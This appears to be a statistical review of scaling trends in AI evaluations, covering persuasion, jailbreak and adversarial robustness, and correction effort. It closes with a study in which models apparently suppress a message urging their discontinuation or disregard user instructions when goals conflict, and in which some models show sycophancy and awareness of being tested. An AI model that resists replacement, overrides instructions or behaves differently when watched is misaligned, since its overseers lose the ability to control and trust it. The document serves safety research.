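| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Effect on opinion (points) | Distance from the line |
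|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 7.2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 | 26 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 | 58 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | 168 | 5.4 | +0.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 | 336 | 4.9 | −0.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 8 | 720 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 | 768 | 7.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 | 1,296 | 6.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 70 | 6,300 | 8.0 | +0.6 |
| Llama3-405B | 405 | 36,450 | 8.7 | −0.1 |

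The three smallest models all fall below the line, and most of the larger ones lie on or above it. A trend that rises quickly and then slows would produce this pattern. An unweighted parabola fitted to the ten points has a slope of 3.2 points per tenfold increase at the smallest model and 1.2 at the largest. The squared term is not significant (p = 0.2), so an analyst who required significance would report a straight line.

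But the slope at the largest model has a 95% interval of −0.6 to 3.0, so the data are compatible with both a trend that has stopped rising by 405 billion parameters and one that is speeding up. Over the next two tenfold increases in compute, the published line for these models predicts a gain of 3.7 points, while the parabola predicts 1.3. The statistical test can't distinguish between these forecasts, and neither is very reliable, since there is no particular reason to expect a parabola to hold outside the data.

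A power calculation suggests that, with 20 models, a test of the squared term would detect a substantial bend only about one time in six. In this calculation, the models are spread evenly over the compute range of the whole panel, from 7 × 10²¹ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true slope falls steadily from 2.4 points per tenfold increase in compute at the bottom of the range to 0.8 at the top. The models scatter around this curve with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, the same as the scatter of the 22 estimates around the line for all models.

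To detect it 80% of the time, the evaluator would need about 190 models. If the scatter were only 0.8 points, as it is among the uniformly tuned models, about 60 would be enough. Holding post-training constant therefore helps as much as tripling the number of models. As with extra test items, recruiting more participants would help less.

With 20 models and a scatter of 1.4 points, the test would detect a bend four times in five only if the bend were extreme. The slope would have to fall from about 4 points per tenfold increase in scale to below zero, so that the largest models were less persuasive than slightly smaller ones. The null result makes a reversal of that size unlikely, but it does little to rule out gradual flattening.

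The convention of preferring the line unless the GAM is significantly better guards against mistaking noise for a bend, a real danger with 12 estimates. Hackenburg and colleagues also chose it before seeing the data. Their pre-registered analysis covered all models together. They added the separate analyses of uniformly tuned and developer-tuned models later, so a bend found in only one of these analyses would have been weaker evidence than its score suggested.

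The convention also favors the line. Even when the data are weak, the line is reported by default unless the curve predicts sufficiently better. If the rule had been to report whichever fit predicted better, the trend would have been curved for the uniformly tuned models and straight for the others. The supplement reports the differences and their standard errors, so readers can apply their own rule.

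### Post-training at equal scale

Among the uniformly tuned models, a tenfold increase in compute is associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among the developer-tuned models, the figure is 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85), and the interval includes both zero and, narrowly, 1.83. A direct test of the difference between the slopes gives −1.39 (−2.72 to −0.11), so the slopes probably differ, though perhaps not by much.

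The two groups could differ in slope because they cover different ranges of compute. Every model in the panel below 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is uniformly tuned, and every model above 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is developer-tuned. If persuasiveness levelled off at high compute regardless of post-training, the developer-tuned group would show a flatter slope because its models tend to have used more compute. A curve fitted to all the models has the converse problem, because a change of post-training partway along the compute axis can look like an effect of scale.

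Comparing the two groups where their compute overlaps helps to separate these explanations. In this range, the uniformly tuned models rise from 6.3 points (Qwen1.5-72B) to 8.0 (Llama3-70B) and 8.7 (Llama3-405B), while the developer-tuned models score 8.7, 7.7, 8.5 and 8.4, with no visible trend. Post-training therefore seems to matter at equal compute, although this comparison includes only seven models.

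Two matched pairs show this more directly. Two versions of Qwen1.5-72B share the same pretraining, but the one with the researchers' uniform tuning moved opinions by 6.3 points and the one with its developer's tuning moved them by 8.7. In the third study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version (95% interval 2.9 to 4.1), though Hackenburg and colleagues place both at the same training compute. Their line for all models rises by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a 3.5-point gain along it would take about 160 times as much compute.

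The second study varied post-training experimentally. It trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then used that model to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 5.9 to 9.0 points and that of the 405-billion version from 7.6 to 9.8, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.7 points to 0.8. The narrowing is within the margin of error, but if it is real, the slope with scale depends on what developers do after pretraining, and there is no single scaling curve for a smoother to estimate.

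The factual accuracy of the models' claims shows a similar contrast, rising reliably with model size among uniformly tuned models but varying widely among developer-tuned ones. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of the much older and smaller GPT-3.5.

### Errors on the horizontal axis

A standard regression assumes that the analyst knows each model's scale exactly, which is false for closed models. In the conversation experiment, eight of the ten estimates for developer-tuned models use outsiders' guesses of compute, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI. The GPT-4.5 figure is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by ten, a factor taken from comments by industry insiders.

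Random errors of this kind flatten a trend. If V is the variance of the true log-compute values and E is the variance of the errors, and the errors are unrelated to the true values, the expected slope is

true slope × V / (V + E)

Errors weaken a bend more than a slope, because they multiply the coefficient on a squared term by roughly the square of that ratio. They also make a sharp threshold look like a gradual rise, since some models just below it are recorded as above it, and vice versa.

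The formula shows how large the errors in the compute estimates would have to be to explain the flat trend among developer-tuned models. The plotted log-compute values of the seven models have a standard deviation of about 1.0, or a factor of ten in compute. If the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two, the slope would shrink by about 9%. To shrink it from 1.83 to 0.32, they would have to be typically wrong by a factor of eight or nine. Estimates for closed models are rough, but their errors are probably smaller than that.

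Errors that affect only one end of the axis are worse, because they can create or hide a bend. The sizes of the open models are public, so the guessed sizes are mostly those of the largest models. In the message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues put GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus at 300 billion parameters, which they call a conservative lower bound because unconfirmed reports put both above a trillion. Moving a model from 300 billion to 1 trillion parameters shifts it right by about half a tenfold step. On a line that rises 2.9 points with each tenfold increase in size, that shift raises the model's expected effect by 1.5 points.

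If the true trend is straight and the two models have a trillion parameters, plotting them at 300 billion would put them 1.5 points above the line and make the trend seem to speed up. If the trend instead looks straight with the models at 300 billion, moving them to a trillion makes it flatten at the top.

Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis with assumed sizes up to and beyond a trillion parameters and got substantively similar results. This check is most useful when it covers the squared and cubed terms as well as the slope, because the squared and cubed terms depend heavily on the positions of the end points.

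Even published figures can be inconsistent. The table of models in the conversation experiment lists Qwen1.5-110B-chat with 110 billion parameters, 4 trillion training tokens and 1.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 2.64 × 10²⁴. The discrepancy shifts the model by an eighth of an order of magnitude, which changes its value on the fitted line by only 0.2 points.

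### Parameters or compute

Choosing between parameters and compute is a related problem, because both are imperfect proxies for whatever makes a model persuasive. Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B used almost the same training compute, but the Qwen model has four times as many parameters and was 2.1 points more persuasive. This gap is all scatter between models when persuasiveness is plotted against compute, but most of it is part of the trend when plotted against parameters.

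Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B show the opposite pattern. They are almost the same size, but the Llama model used nearly five times as much compute and was 1.7 points more persuasive. The difference in compute accounts for most of that gap, which parameter count doesn't explain.

For the ten uniformly tuned models in the table, an unweighted line fits about equally well against compute, with a scatter of 0.8 points, and against parameters, with a scatter of 0.9. The evidence for a bend is weaker with parameters, where the squared term is about 1.0 times its standard error, compared with 1.4 for compute. An evaluator who finds a bend on one axis should therefore check whether it remains on the other before reporting it.

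Against parameter count, the unweighted line for the ten models in conversation rises by 2.8 points per tenfold increase, almost the same as the 2.9 in the message experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation may benefit more from scale than static messages do, but comparing both experiments on this axis shows no sign of that. The panels, issues and countries all differ, so the agreement may be partly luck.

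### Adjusting for task completion

In the message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to explain why larger models persuade more. They gave each message a task-completion score from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. GPT-4 did most of the scoring, after agreeing with human raters 96% of the time on a sample of 200 messages.

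Only this score reliably predicted persuasiveness among the features the researchers examined, which included length, readability, and moral and emotional language. The relation was strongly curved. Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated effect on opinion, while the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models had higher scores, and the two frontier models had perfect scores. When the researchers added the score to the main regression, the slope for model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

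Scale may still matter despite this result, because task completion is partly a consequence of scale and a mediator through which size may affect persuasion. Adjusting for it changes what the regression estimates, from how much more persuasive larger models are to how much more persuasive they are than smaller models that complete the task equally well.

Suppose that persuasion depends only on completing the task, and that models of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters complete it 40, 70, 100 and 100% of the time, shifting opinion by 4, 7, 10 and 10 points. Adjusting for task completion then reduces the estimated effect of size to zero, but replacing the smallest model with one of 100 billion parameters still raises persuasion by 6 points. The unadjusted curve is therefore the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know how persuasive larger models are.

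The adjustment matters for forecasts because it suggests where the trend might stop. In the invented example, the first three models lie on a perfectly straight line, but the gains have ended by the fourth. An evaluator with only the first three could not see this in the persuasion scores, but the completion score of 100% would be a warning. This is the best argument for the ceiling that Hackenburg and colleagues predict. But it holds only if task completion is the whole explanation, and messages with a perfect score on a three-point checklist could still be argued much better.

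Their account also implies that the trend with model size should look like an S, with persuasion near zero until models can complete the task and leveling off once they all do. A squared term would miss an S that is symmetric about the middle of the size range, because the curvature in the lower half cancels that in the upper half. The cubed term could detect it, but failing to find an S in a panel of only 24 models is weak evidence that the trend isn't S-shaped.

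Two statistical problems make the adjusted slope hard to interpret, even as an estimate of how persuasion changes with model size when task completion is held fixed. One is concurvity, which means that one covariate is close to a smooth function of another. Task completion rises along a curve with model size, so the panel has few large models that do the task badly or small models that do it perfectly, and the regression has little information to separate the effects of size and task completion.

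The other problem is confounding. Suppose better training data improves both task completion and the quality of a model's arguments. A small model that scores as well as a large one then probably had better data, which also makes it more persuasive. Comparing models with equal scores would favour the small ones and make the effect of size look smaller than it is. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed both variables and did not design the experiment to test mediation. They did not pre-register the analysis, and they advise treating its conclusion as tentative. The journal version's abstract accordingly calls task completion a "potential mediator".

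The conversation experiment offers firmer evidence about a different mechanism, the number of checkable claims a model makes, because the researchers randomised the approach each model was told to use. There were eight approaches, such as storytelling, moral appeals, or facts and evidence. Those that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. This is not conclusive either, because the instructions may have changed other things besides the number of claims. But random assignment made the mix of people and models about the same under every approach, which adjusting for an observed score cannot guarantee.

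## Adversarial robustness: trends within and across model families

Among the persuasion models, the slope with compute seemed to depend on who had done the post-training. Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to resist inputs designed to make it fail, also depends heavily on the developer's training choices. Most panels mix models from different developers, so some researchers have measured robustness within single model families instead.

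### One experiment in two families

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI ran such a study in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024; presented at ICML 2025). They turned Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion) into classifiers. The six tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and saying which of two words is longer. An automated attack then added a short string of text to each input.

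The outcome is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified examples that the model gets wrong when attacked. This rate excludes examples the model got wrong before the attack, so those errors don't count as a lack of robustness.

Before any safety training, the effect of model size varied by task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word lengths, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging which of two replies is more harmless, but not on spam.

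In a seventh test, the Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests, and robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' existing safety training. The score covers only requests that a model refused before the attack, and the smallest model refused just 56% of all requests at that stage. Those were presumably the easiest to refuse, which would inflate its score, so the true trend may be steeper than the measured one.

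Some of the unevenness is noise. An early report on the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), found two places on the film-review task where the median of three fine-tuning runs got worse from one Pythia size to the next. With ten sizes, noise around a straight trend would often produce this. Suppose the underlying success rate falls by 9 points at each of nine steps, from near 100% to below 20%, and the medians scatter around that trend with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each step then has a 26% chance of showing a rise, so on average two or three of the nine will.

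Three fine-tuning runs also don't capture the random variation from pretraining, because each Pythia size was pretrained only once. As a substitute, the researchers fine-tuned from several checkpoints saved during the last 3% of pretraining. The choice of checkpoint and random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. A confidence band based only on variation between fine-tuning runs will therefore be too narrow.

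### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on the results, produced clearer trends. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total. The larger models that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

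Model size also affected how well the protection carried over to new attacks. When the attack string appeared 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger Pythia models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no size was reliably protected.

A difference in attack strength weakens the comparison of rounds. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, so that every model used similar compute. Over the course of each model's training, they raised the strength of the attacks from 8 to 64 iterations. By the fifth round, the largest model was training against attacks of 64 iterations, but the smallest against attacks of only about 13. Larger models may therefore have needed fewer rounds partly because the attacks they trained against grew stronger more quickly.

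### How pooling invents a bend

Howe and colleagues analysed their two families separately, but many studies combine models from several. Pooling families can produce a bend that none of them shows. Suppose that three families cover different parts of the size range, and that the failure rate falls by 5 points with each tenfold increase in size in all of them:

| Failure rate (%) | Smallest size | 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
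|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 30 | 25 | | |
| Family B | | 45 | 40 | |
| Family C | | | 30 | 25 |
| Average of all models | 30 | 35 | 35 | 25 |

The averages form an inverted U, as if models became less safe before becoming safer. A straight line fitted to the six averages falls by only 1.4 points per step. The bend appears because family B has a higher failure rate at every size and its models are in the middle of the size range. Testing each model on more items would only make this false bend look more certain.

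This can happen only if the families differ in level and cover different sizes. If all three families had models at all four sizes, the differences in level would cancel and the averages would fall by 5 points at each step.

### Twelve models from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters

Real panels tend to meet both conditions. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, a single-author study from a hackathon, tested twelve models on 400 harmful requests wrapped in published jailbreak templates. Two families had three sizes each, and the success rate fell steeply in both:

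| Attack success rate (%) | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8 (0.5B) | 51.2 (7B) | 12.6 (72B) |
| Llama | 65.6 (1B) | 53.8 (3B) | 17.4 (70B) |

The Llama trend is almost straight, falling by 25 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and 27 between the last two. The Qwen2.5 trend bends, steepening from 17 points per tenfold increase to 38. The bend also appears in log-odds, and it is about four times its standard error, counting only sampling error.

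But the test conditions also changed at the bend. Pal ran the models below 8 billion parameters locally, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and ran the large ones through commercial hosts with different text-generation settings. If running models locally raised the success rate by 21 points, that would account for the whole bend. This would be a large effect, since earlier work found that 4-bit compression usually changes refusals only mildly, but the different settings may add to it. Pal did not run any model both ways, which would have measured the effect. The straight Llama trend is no more reliable, because its two small models belong to a newer generation than the large one.

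Two models fall far from these trends. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a success rate of 25.4%, while a line between the two smaller Qwen2.5 models gives 56% at that size. Mixtral's rate was 41.0%, compared with 20% on the Qwen2.5 line at its total of 47 billion parameters. But Mixtral uses only about 13 billion parameters for each token, and the line gives 41% at that size, so it is an outlier only by total count. By that count, it is also the only model of known size between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so a smoother fitted to the pooled panel would bend towards it.

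The classifier that judged the replies was less reliable for the weaker models, agreeing with a human reviewer less often as the success rate rose. When Pal subtracted each model's share of confused replies from its success rate, the overall difference by size remained. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones. Phi-3.5-mini dropped to 16%, still far below the other small models but now about level with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

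The difference between small and large models in sensitivity to the templates also looks much larger in percentage points than in log-odds. Compared with plain requests, the templates raised the success rate by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 11 for the largest. In log-odds, these increases were 2.9 and 2.1, and the increases for all twelve models were between 1.7 and 2.9.

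### What relatives are worth

Even when pooling creates no false bend, models from one family carry less information than the same number of unrelated models. Suppose that a panel has 24 models in six families of four, and that relatives' deviations from the overall trend have a correlation of 0.6. The average of all 24 is then only as precise as the average of

24 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.6) = 8.6

independent models. The same figure applies to the slope with scale if each family's models are all about the same size, because comparing sizes then means comparing families.

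The opposite holds if every family covers the same range of sizes. Models in the same family share part of their deviation from the trend, and that part cancels when the analyst compares them with each other. Only 40% of the variance remains, so the slope estimate from the 24 models is as precise as one from 60 independent models (24/0.4). Someone assembling a panel should therefore choose families whose model sizes overlap as much as possible.

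This gain assumes that all families have the same slope. If slopes differ, six families provide only six observations of how robustness changes with scale, however many models each contains. Slopes probably do differ. Pal cites a study in which the success rate of attacks on models distilled from DeepSeek rose with model size, from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

### Four remedies and their costs

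The simplest remedy is to give each family its own intercept, so that only comparisons between models in the same family determine the slope. In the example with three families, this recovers the fall of 5 points per step exactly. Letting the trend take any shape would leave no degrees of freedom, because three intercepts and three steps make six unknowns for six data points.

More flexible versions cost more. For 24 models in six families of four, the counts are as follows, with each curve having 3 effective degrees of freedom:

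| Trend fitted | Degrees of freedom used | Left to estimate noise |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all models | 2 | 22 |
| A common line with an intercept per family | 7 | 17 |
| A common curve with an intercept per family | 8 | 16 |
| A separate line per family | 12 | 12 |
| A separate curve per family | 18 | 6 |

The table understates how much information is lost by fitting family intercepts in panels with many lone models. A family with one member adds nothing to the slope estimate, since its intercept fits its score exactly. In Pal's panel, only the six Llama and Qwen2.5 models would contribute to the estimate, leaving three degrees of freedom after two intercepts and a slope. Treating the intercepts as random draws from a common distribution keeps some information from the lone models. But it assumes that a family's intercept is unrelated to the sizes of its models, which is false if the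 developers of the largest models also do the most safety training.

Family-specific smooths allow the shape of the trend to differ as well. With four sizes per family, each separate curve has less data than the five-model worked example. A common compromise is to fit one shared curve and penalise each family's departures from it. The curve for a family with ten sizes, such as Pythia, can then take its own shape, while the curve for a family with three stays close to the shared one. The analyst still needs several families with many sizes to estimate how strong the penalty on departures should be.

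The analyst can keep the same statistical model and change the cross-validation to leave out whole families. When only one AI model is hidden, its relatives remain in the data. If deviations within a family have a correlation of 0.6, three relatives predict 49% of the variance in the hidden model's deviation. When the relatives are close in size, a flexible curve can follow the family up or down and score well for reasons unrelated to scale. Hiding the whole family prevents this, but it leaves six test cases instead of 24, and hiding the family with the largest models turns the test into an extrapolation. The hidden family's level is also unknown, so its prediction errors include the full spread between families, which can obscure a modest bend. Scoring only the differences between models in the hidden family removes that spread from the errors.

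Latent-variable scaling models put all model families on a common axis. Ruan and colleagues summarise each model's results on standard benchmarks in a few capability scores and assume that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Each family needs an intercept and a slope against log compute for each capability score, and all families share one relation between capability and the outcome. The method requires a full set of benchmark results for every model. The shared relation is also doubtful for robustness, because adversarial training can greatly change robustness while barely changing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

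### How one model can move a forecast

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) shows the effect of a very small panel. It concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. When a call fails, the agent's transcript usually keeps both the call and the error message, on the assumption that the model will avoid repeating the call. Gumaan measured how this record changes the log probability that the model will write the same call again. A positive score means the record discourages repetition.

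The six models came from four families and had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. All six scored negative on the tool-calling test, from −23.9 to −12.4, meaning the record made repetition more likely. A line fitted to the six scores rises by 9.5 per tenfold increase in parameters and crosses zero at 37.6 billion parameters, about 22 times the size of the largest model tested. Dropping one model at a time shifts the crossing to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan cites this range as a reason not to trust the extrapolation.

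Refitting the line to the published averages shows that the crossing depends most on the smallest and largest models. Dropping the smallest moves the crossing to the top of the range, and dropping the largest moves it to the bottom. The smallest model has a weight of 0.66 in its own fitted value, twice the average for the six models. The slope changes only from about 8 to 11, but because the axis is logarithmic, the model size at the crossing differs fourfold.

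Dropping one model at a time still understates the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.6 to 19.5, so the six scores are compatible with a trend that never reaches zero.

Gumaan bases the claim about scale on comparisons within a family instead. This is the better choice, but only one of the four families, SmolLM2, has more than one size. Its three models score −23.9, −18.6 and −13.9. The score improves by 12 per tenfold increase in parameters between the first two models and by 7 between the last two. If the slower rate continued, the score would reach zero at about 170 billion parameters, but three models are too few to show whether the improvement is slowing.

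### A sweep of one family

Canale used the FAR.AI data to study how much adversarial training compute it takes to make a model robust, meaning that the attack success rate on the spam task falls to 10% and stays there. He fitted this compute with a power law, a·N^α, where N is the number of parameters. The preprint has one author and has not been peer reviewed, but he registered the analysis before looking at any outcomes.

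Across eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, α is 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much adversarial training. This agrees with the finding of Howe and colleagues that larger models need more compute in total. However, the compute needed grows more slowly than pretraining compute, which is proportional to N for Pythia. It falls from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

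The estimate of α is much more stable than Gumaan's crossing point. Leaving out one size at a time gives values between 0.55 and 0.66. On three other tasks, α is between 0.35 and 0.49. The estimate is more stable partly because the sizes span a factor of more than 300, and partly because α describes the trend within the range of the data, while the crossing point lies far outside it.

Estimates of α would be much less precise with fewer sizes in the sweep. The efforts in this analysis scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.59 on the natural-log scale. With that much scatter, Canale's formula gives an interval of about ±0.5 for α from five sizes spanning a factor of 100, which is too wide to distinguish 0.6 from 1.

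The FAR.AI training recipe also changed with model size. Canale points out that attack strength increased more slowly for the small models, which probably raised the compute they needed and would make α too low. Only the four smallest models had the same number of rounds, and their estimate of 0.25 is inconclusive, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The exponent is also specific to the training method. After training on a weaker attack, none of the models reached the 10% target against the stronger one.

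### Why small models can understate later growth

A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but Canale shows that a sum of power laws is not. Suppose that making a model safe means correcting two kinds of failure, and that the total effort is

N^0.5 + 0.01·N^1.5

with N measured in multiples of the smallest model. The local slope is the exponent that applies near one particular size:

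| N | Total effort | Share from the second term | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 9% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 20 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 348 | 91% | 1.41 |

The local slope is the average of the two exponents, 0.5 and 1.5, weighted by each term's share of the effort. The second term contributes very little for small models, but its share grows with N, which raises the slope.

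A power law fitted to the first three sizes has an exponent of 0.65 and predicts an effort of 82 at N = 1,000, less than a quarter of the true value. A smoother, in this case a natural cubic spline through the logarithms of all three efforts, continued as a straight line, predicts 131, which is closer but still too low.

The same holds for any sum of positive power laws. The local slope rises with the natural logarithm of N at a rate equal to the variance of the exponents, weighted by each term's share of the sum, which is never negative. Fits on small models therefore understate later growth whenever the exponents differ. The argument fails if one kind of failure levels off or disappears as models grow. Other processes can also produce the same curve, so a rising slope doesn't prove that the effort is such a sum.

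This bend reflects a real acceleration in total effort, although each part of the effort follows a straight line. The hump in the pooled families, by contrast, came from the mix of models in the panel, and a developer scaling up a model would never see it.

### The Qwen2.5 pilot

Canale then ran a preregistered sweep with a single fine-tuning recipe on seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He measured how much training it took to bring three behaviours within a fixed target: choosing false answers on TruthfulQA, choosing risky answers to questions about topics such as seeking power, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view). He did three training runs per size, except at 72 billion, where he did one.

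The table gives the exponent of the compute required, first for all sizes and then for the models with at least 7 billion parameters:

| Behaviour | All sizes | 7B and above | 95% interval, 7B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.07 to 1.19 |
| Risky answers | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Sycophancy, one run at 72B | 0.89 | 1.22 | 0.17 to 2.27 |
| Sycophancy, three runs at 72B | 0.83 | 0.93 | not given |

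For false and risky answers, adding a squared term showed an upward bend (p = 0.02 and 0.003, respectively). At 72 billion parameters, the fitted parabolas have slopes of 1.15 and 0.99. An exponent well below 1 for the whole range is therefore compatible with effort that grows as fast as model size among the largest models. However, the slope at the end of a parabola is sensitive to small changes in the data, and the interval for false answers runs from 0.04 to 2.34.

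The mixture argument predicts rising slopes, but there are other explanations. The smallest model lost general knowledge while being corrected and met the criteria in only one of its six runs on false and risky answers. The high value measured for this model makes the trend fall steeply at the small end, which alone produces an upward bend.

The exponent for false answers also depends on where each model starts. Before any correction, the share of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest. The target was 10%, so the largest model needed almost no correction. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57, while the exponent for risky answers hardly changed. (The 0.09 differs from the figure in the table because this check used a simpler rule for when a model had met the target.)

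The sharpest bend came from a single training run. For sycophancy, the local slope between 32 and 72 billion parameters was 4.1, which means that the larger model needed about 12 times as many training examples. Canale added two more runs at 72 billion, outside the registered plan, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, much like the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With all three runs included, there was no longer any evidence for a bend (p = 0.83). The unusual run had a large effect because it was the only one at the largest model size, where developers can least afford to repeat a run.

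In a preregistered replication on five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky ones. The exponent for risky answers depends on the smallest model, which never reached the target. Without that model, it is 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

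## Unsanctioned behaviour: capability scores as the horizontal axis

Canale could plot his results against parameter count because the developers of Pythia and Qwen publish it. Most developers of frontier models don't, so researchers who want to include those models often put a measure of capability on the horizontal axis instead. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did this in a study of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or the intentions of the people it works for.

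*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from four developers in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the model. In another, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned act is failing to send it. The researchers registered their questions in advance and used an AI judge to label 628,653 runs.

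Each run set 12 features of the situation independently at random. Six of them, which the study calls strategic, would matter to an agent pursuing its own ends. They include whether the model's goal conflicts with those of the humans, whether it faces replacement, and whether anyone will review its actions. The other six include instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimates the effect of each factor:

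log(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a separate intercept for each pairing of model and environment, and each c is the amount a factor's setting adds to the log-odds. A factor that doubles the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to about 50%.

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improves the regression's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed outcomes. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve it by 60, the other factors alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. Adding the strategic factors first improves it by 60, and adding them after the others improves it by 50. The average is 55, so their share of the total improvement is 55%. In the real data, the strategic factors' share was slightly over half on average and between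 30 and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

### What the study found about capability

To look for trends, Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into capability quartiles, one of five models and three of six. They based the sorting on estimates by the research organisation METR of how long a task each model can complete. For models that METR had not measured, they used the release date and the developer's other models. The role of strategic factors showed no clear trend across the quartiles. They also found no strong trend when they plotted individual models against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

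There is some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of it comes from the email about computer chips. The three Claude 4.5 models practically always sent the email when there was no goal conflict but often didn't when there was one. In many of those cases they asked for clarification instead, which may be a sensible response to a tense situation. Dropping this environment and three others in which the label "unsanctioned" is debatable greatly reduced the effect of goal conflict in the top two quartiles. The evidence that sensitivity to goal conflict rises with capability in general is therefore weak.

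Järviniemi and colleagues say they trust these trends less than the effects within each model. Random assignment makes the runs of one model comparable, but capability was not randomly assigned, and the models also differ in training, in their overall rate of unsanctioned behaviour, and in how often they notice a test. In 30% of the transcripts checked, Claude Opus 4.5 considered or voiced the possibility that it was being tested. The models also misbehaved in different environments. GPT-5 did so in only one of the 11, so almost all the information about what influences GPT-5 comes from that environment.

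### Quartiles as a crude smoother

Averaging within quartiles is a form of smoothing. Each model's fitted value is its quartile's average, so a model in a quartile of six has a weight of one sixth in its own fitted value. Summed over all models, these weights give 4 effective degrees of freedom, about as many as the wavier curves in the worked example. But the fitted curve is flat within each quartile and can change only at the boundaries, so it would miss a U-shaped trend inside one quartile. For example, six models with rates of 30, 20, 10, 10, 20 and 30% have the same average as six models that all score 20%.

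The published counts for the email environment show something else that an average can hide. The table gives the overall percentage of runs with unsanctioned behaviour, averaged over models, with the number of models in brackets. It does not show the effects of the factors that the study focuses on.

| Quartile | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least capable) | 4 (1) | 0 (1) | | 3 (3) | 2.3 |
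| 2 | | 0 (3) | 16 (3) | | 8.0 |
| 3 | 19 (4) | 1 (2) | | | 13.0 |
| 4 (most capable) | 25 (3) | 1 (3) | | | 12.8 |

The overall average rises and then levels off. But OpenAI's models stay near zero throughout, while all the Google models are in the second capability quartile and seven of the eight Anthropic models are in the top two quartiles. Part of the rise therefore reflects which developers' models are in each quartile. The same problem arises when model families cover different ranges of sizes.

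The levelling off depends on the quartile assigned to Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a rate of 59%. It is in the third quartile, although Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, from the same generation, are in the fourth. If it were in the fourth too, the four quartile averages would be 2.3, 8.0, 3.8 and 19.5%, and the trend would dip before rising sharply.

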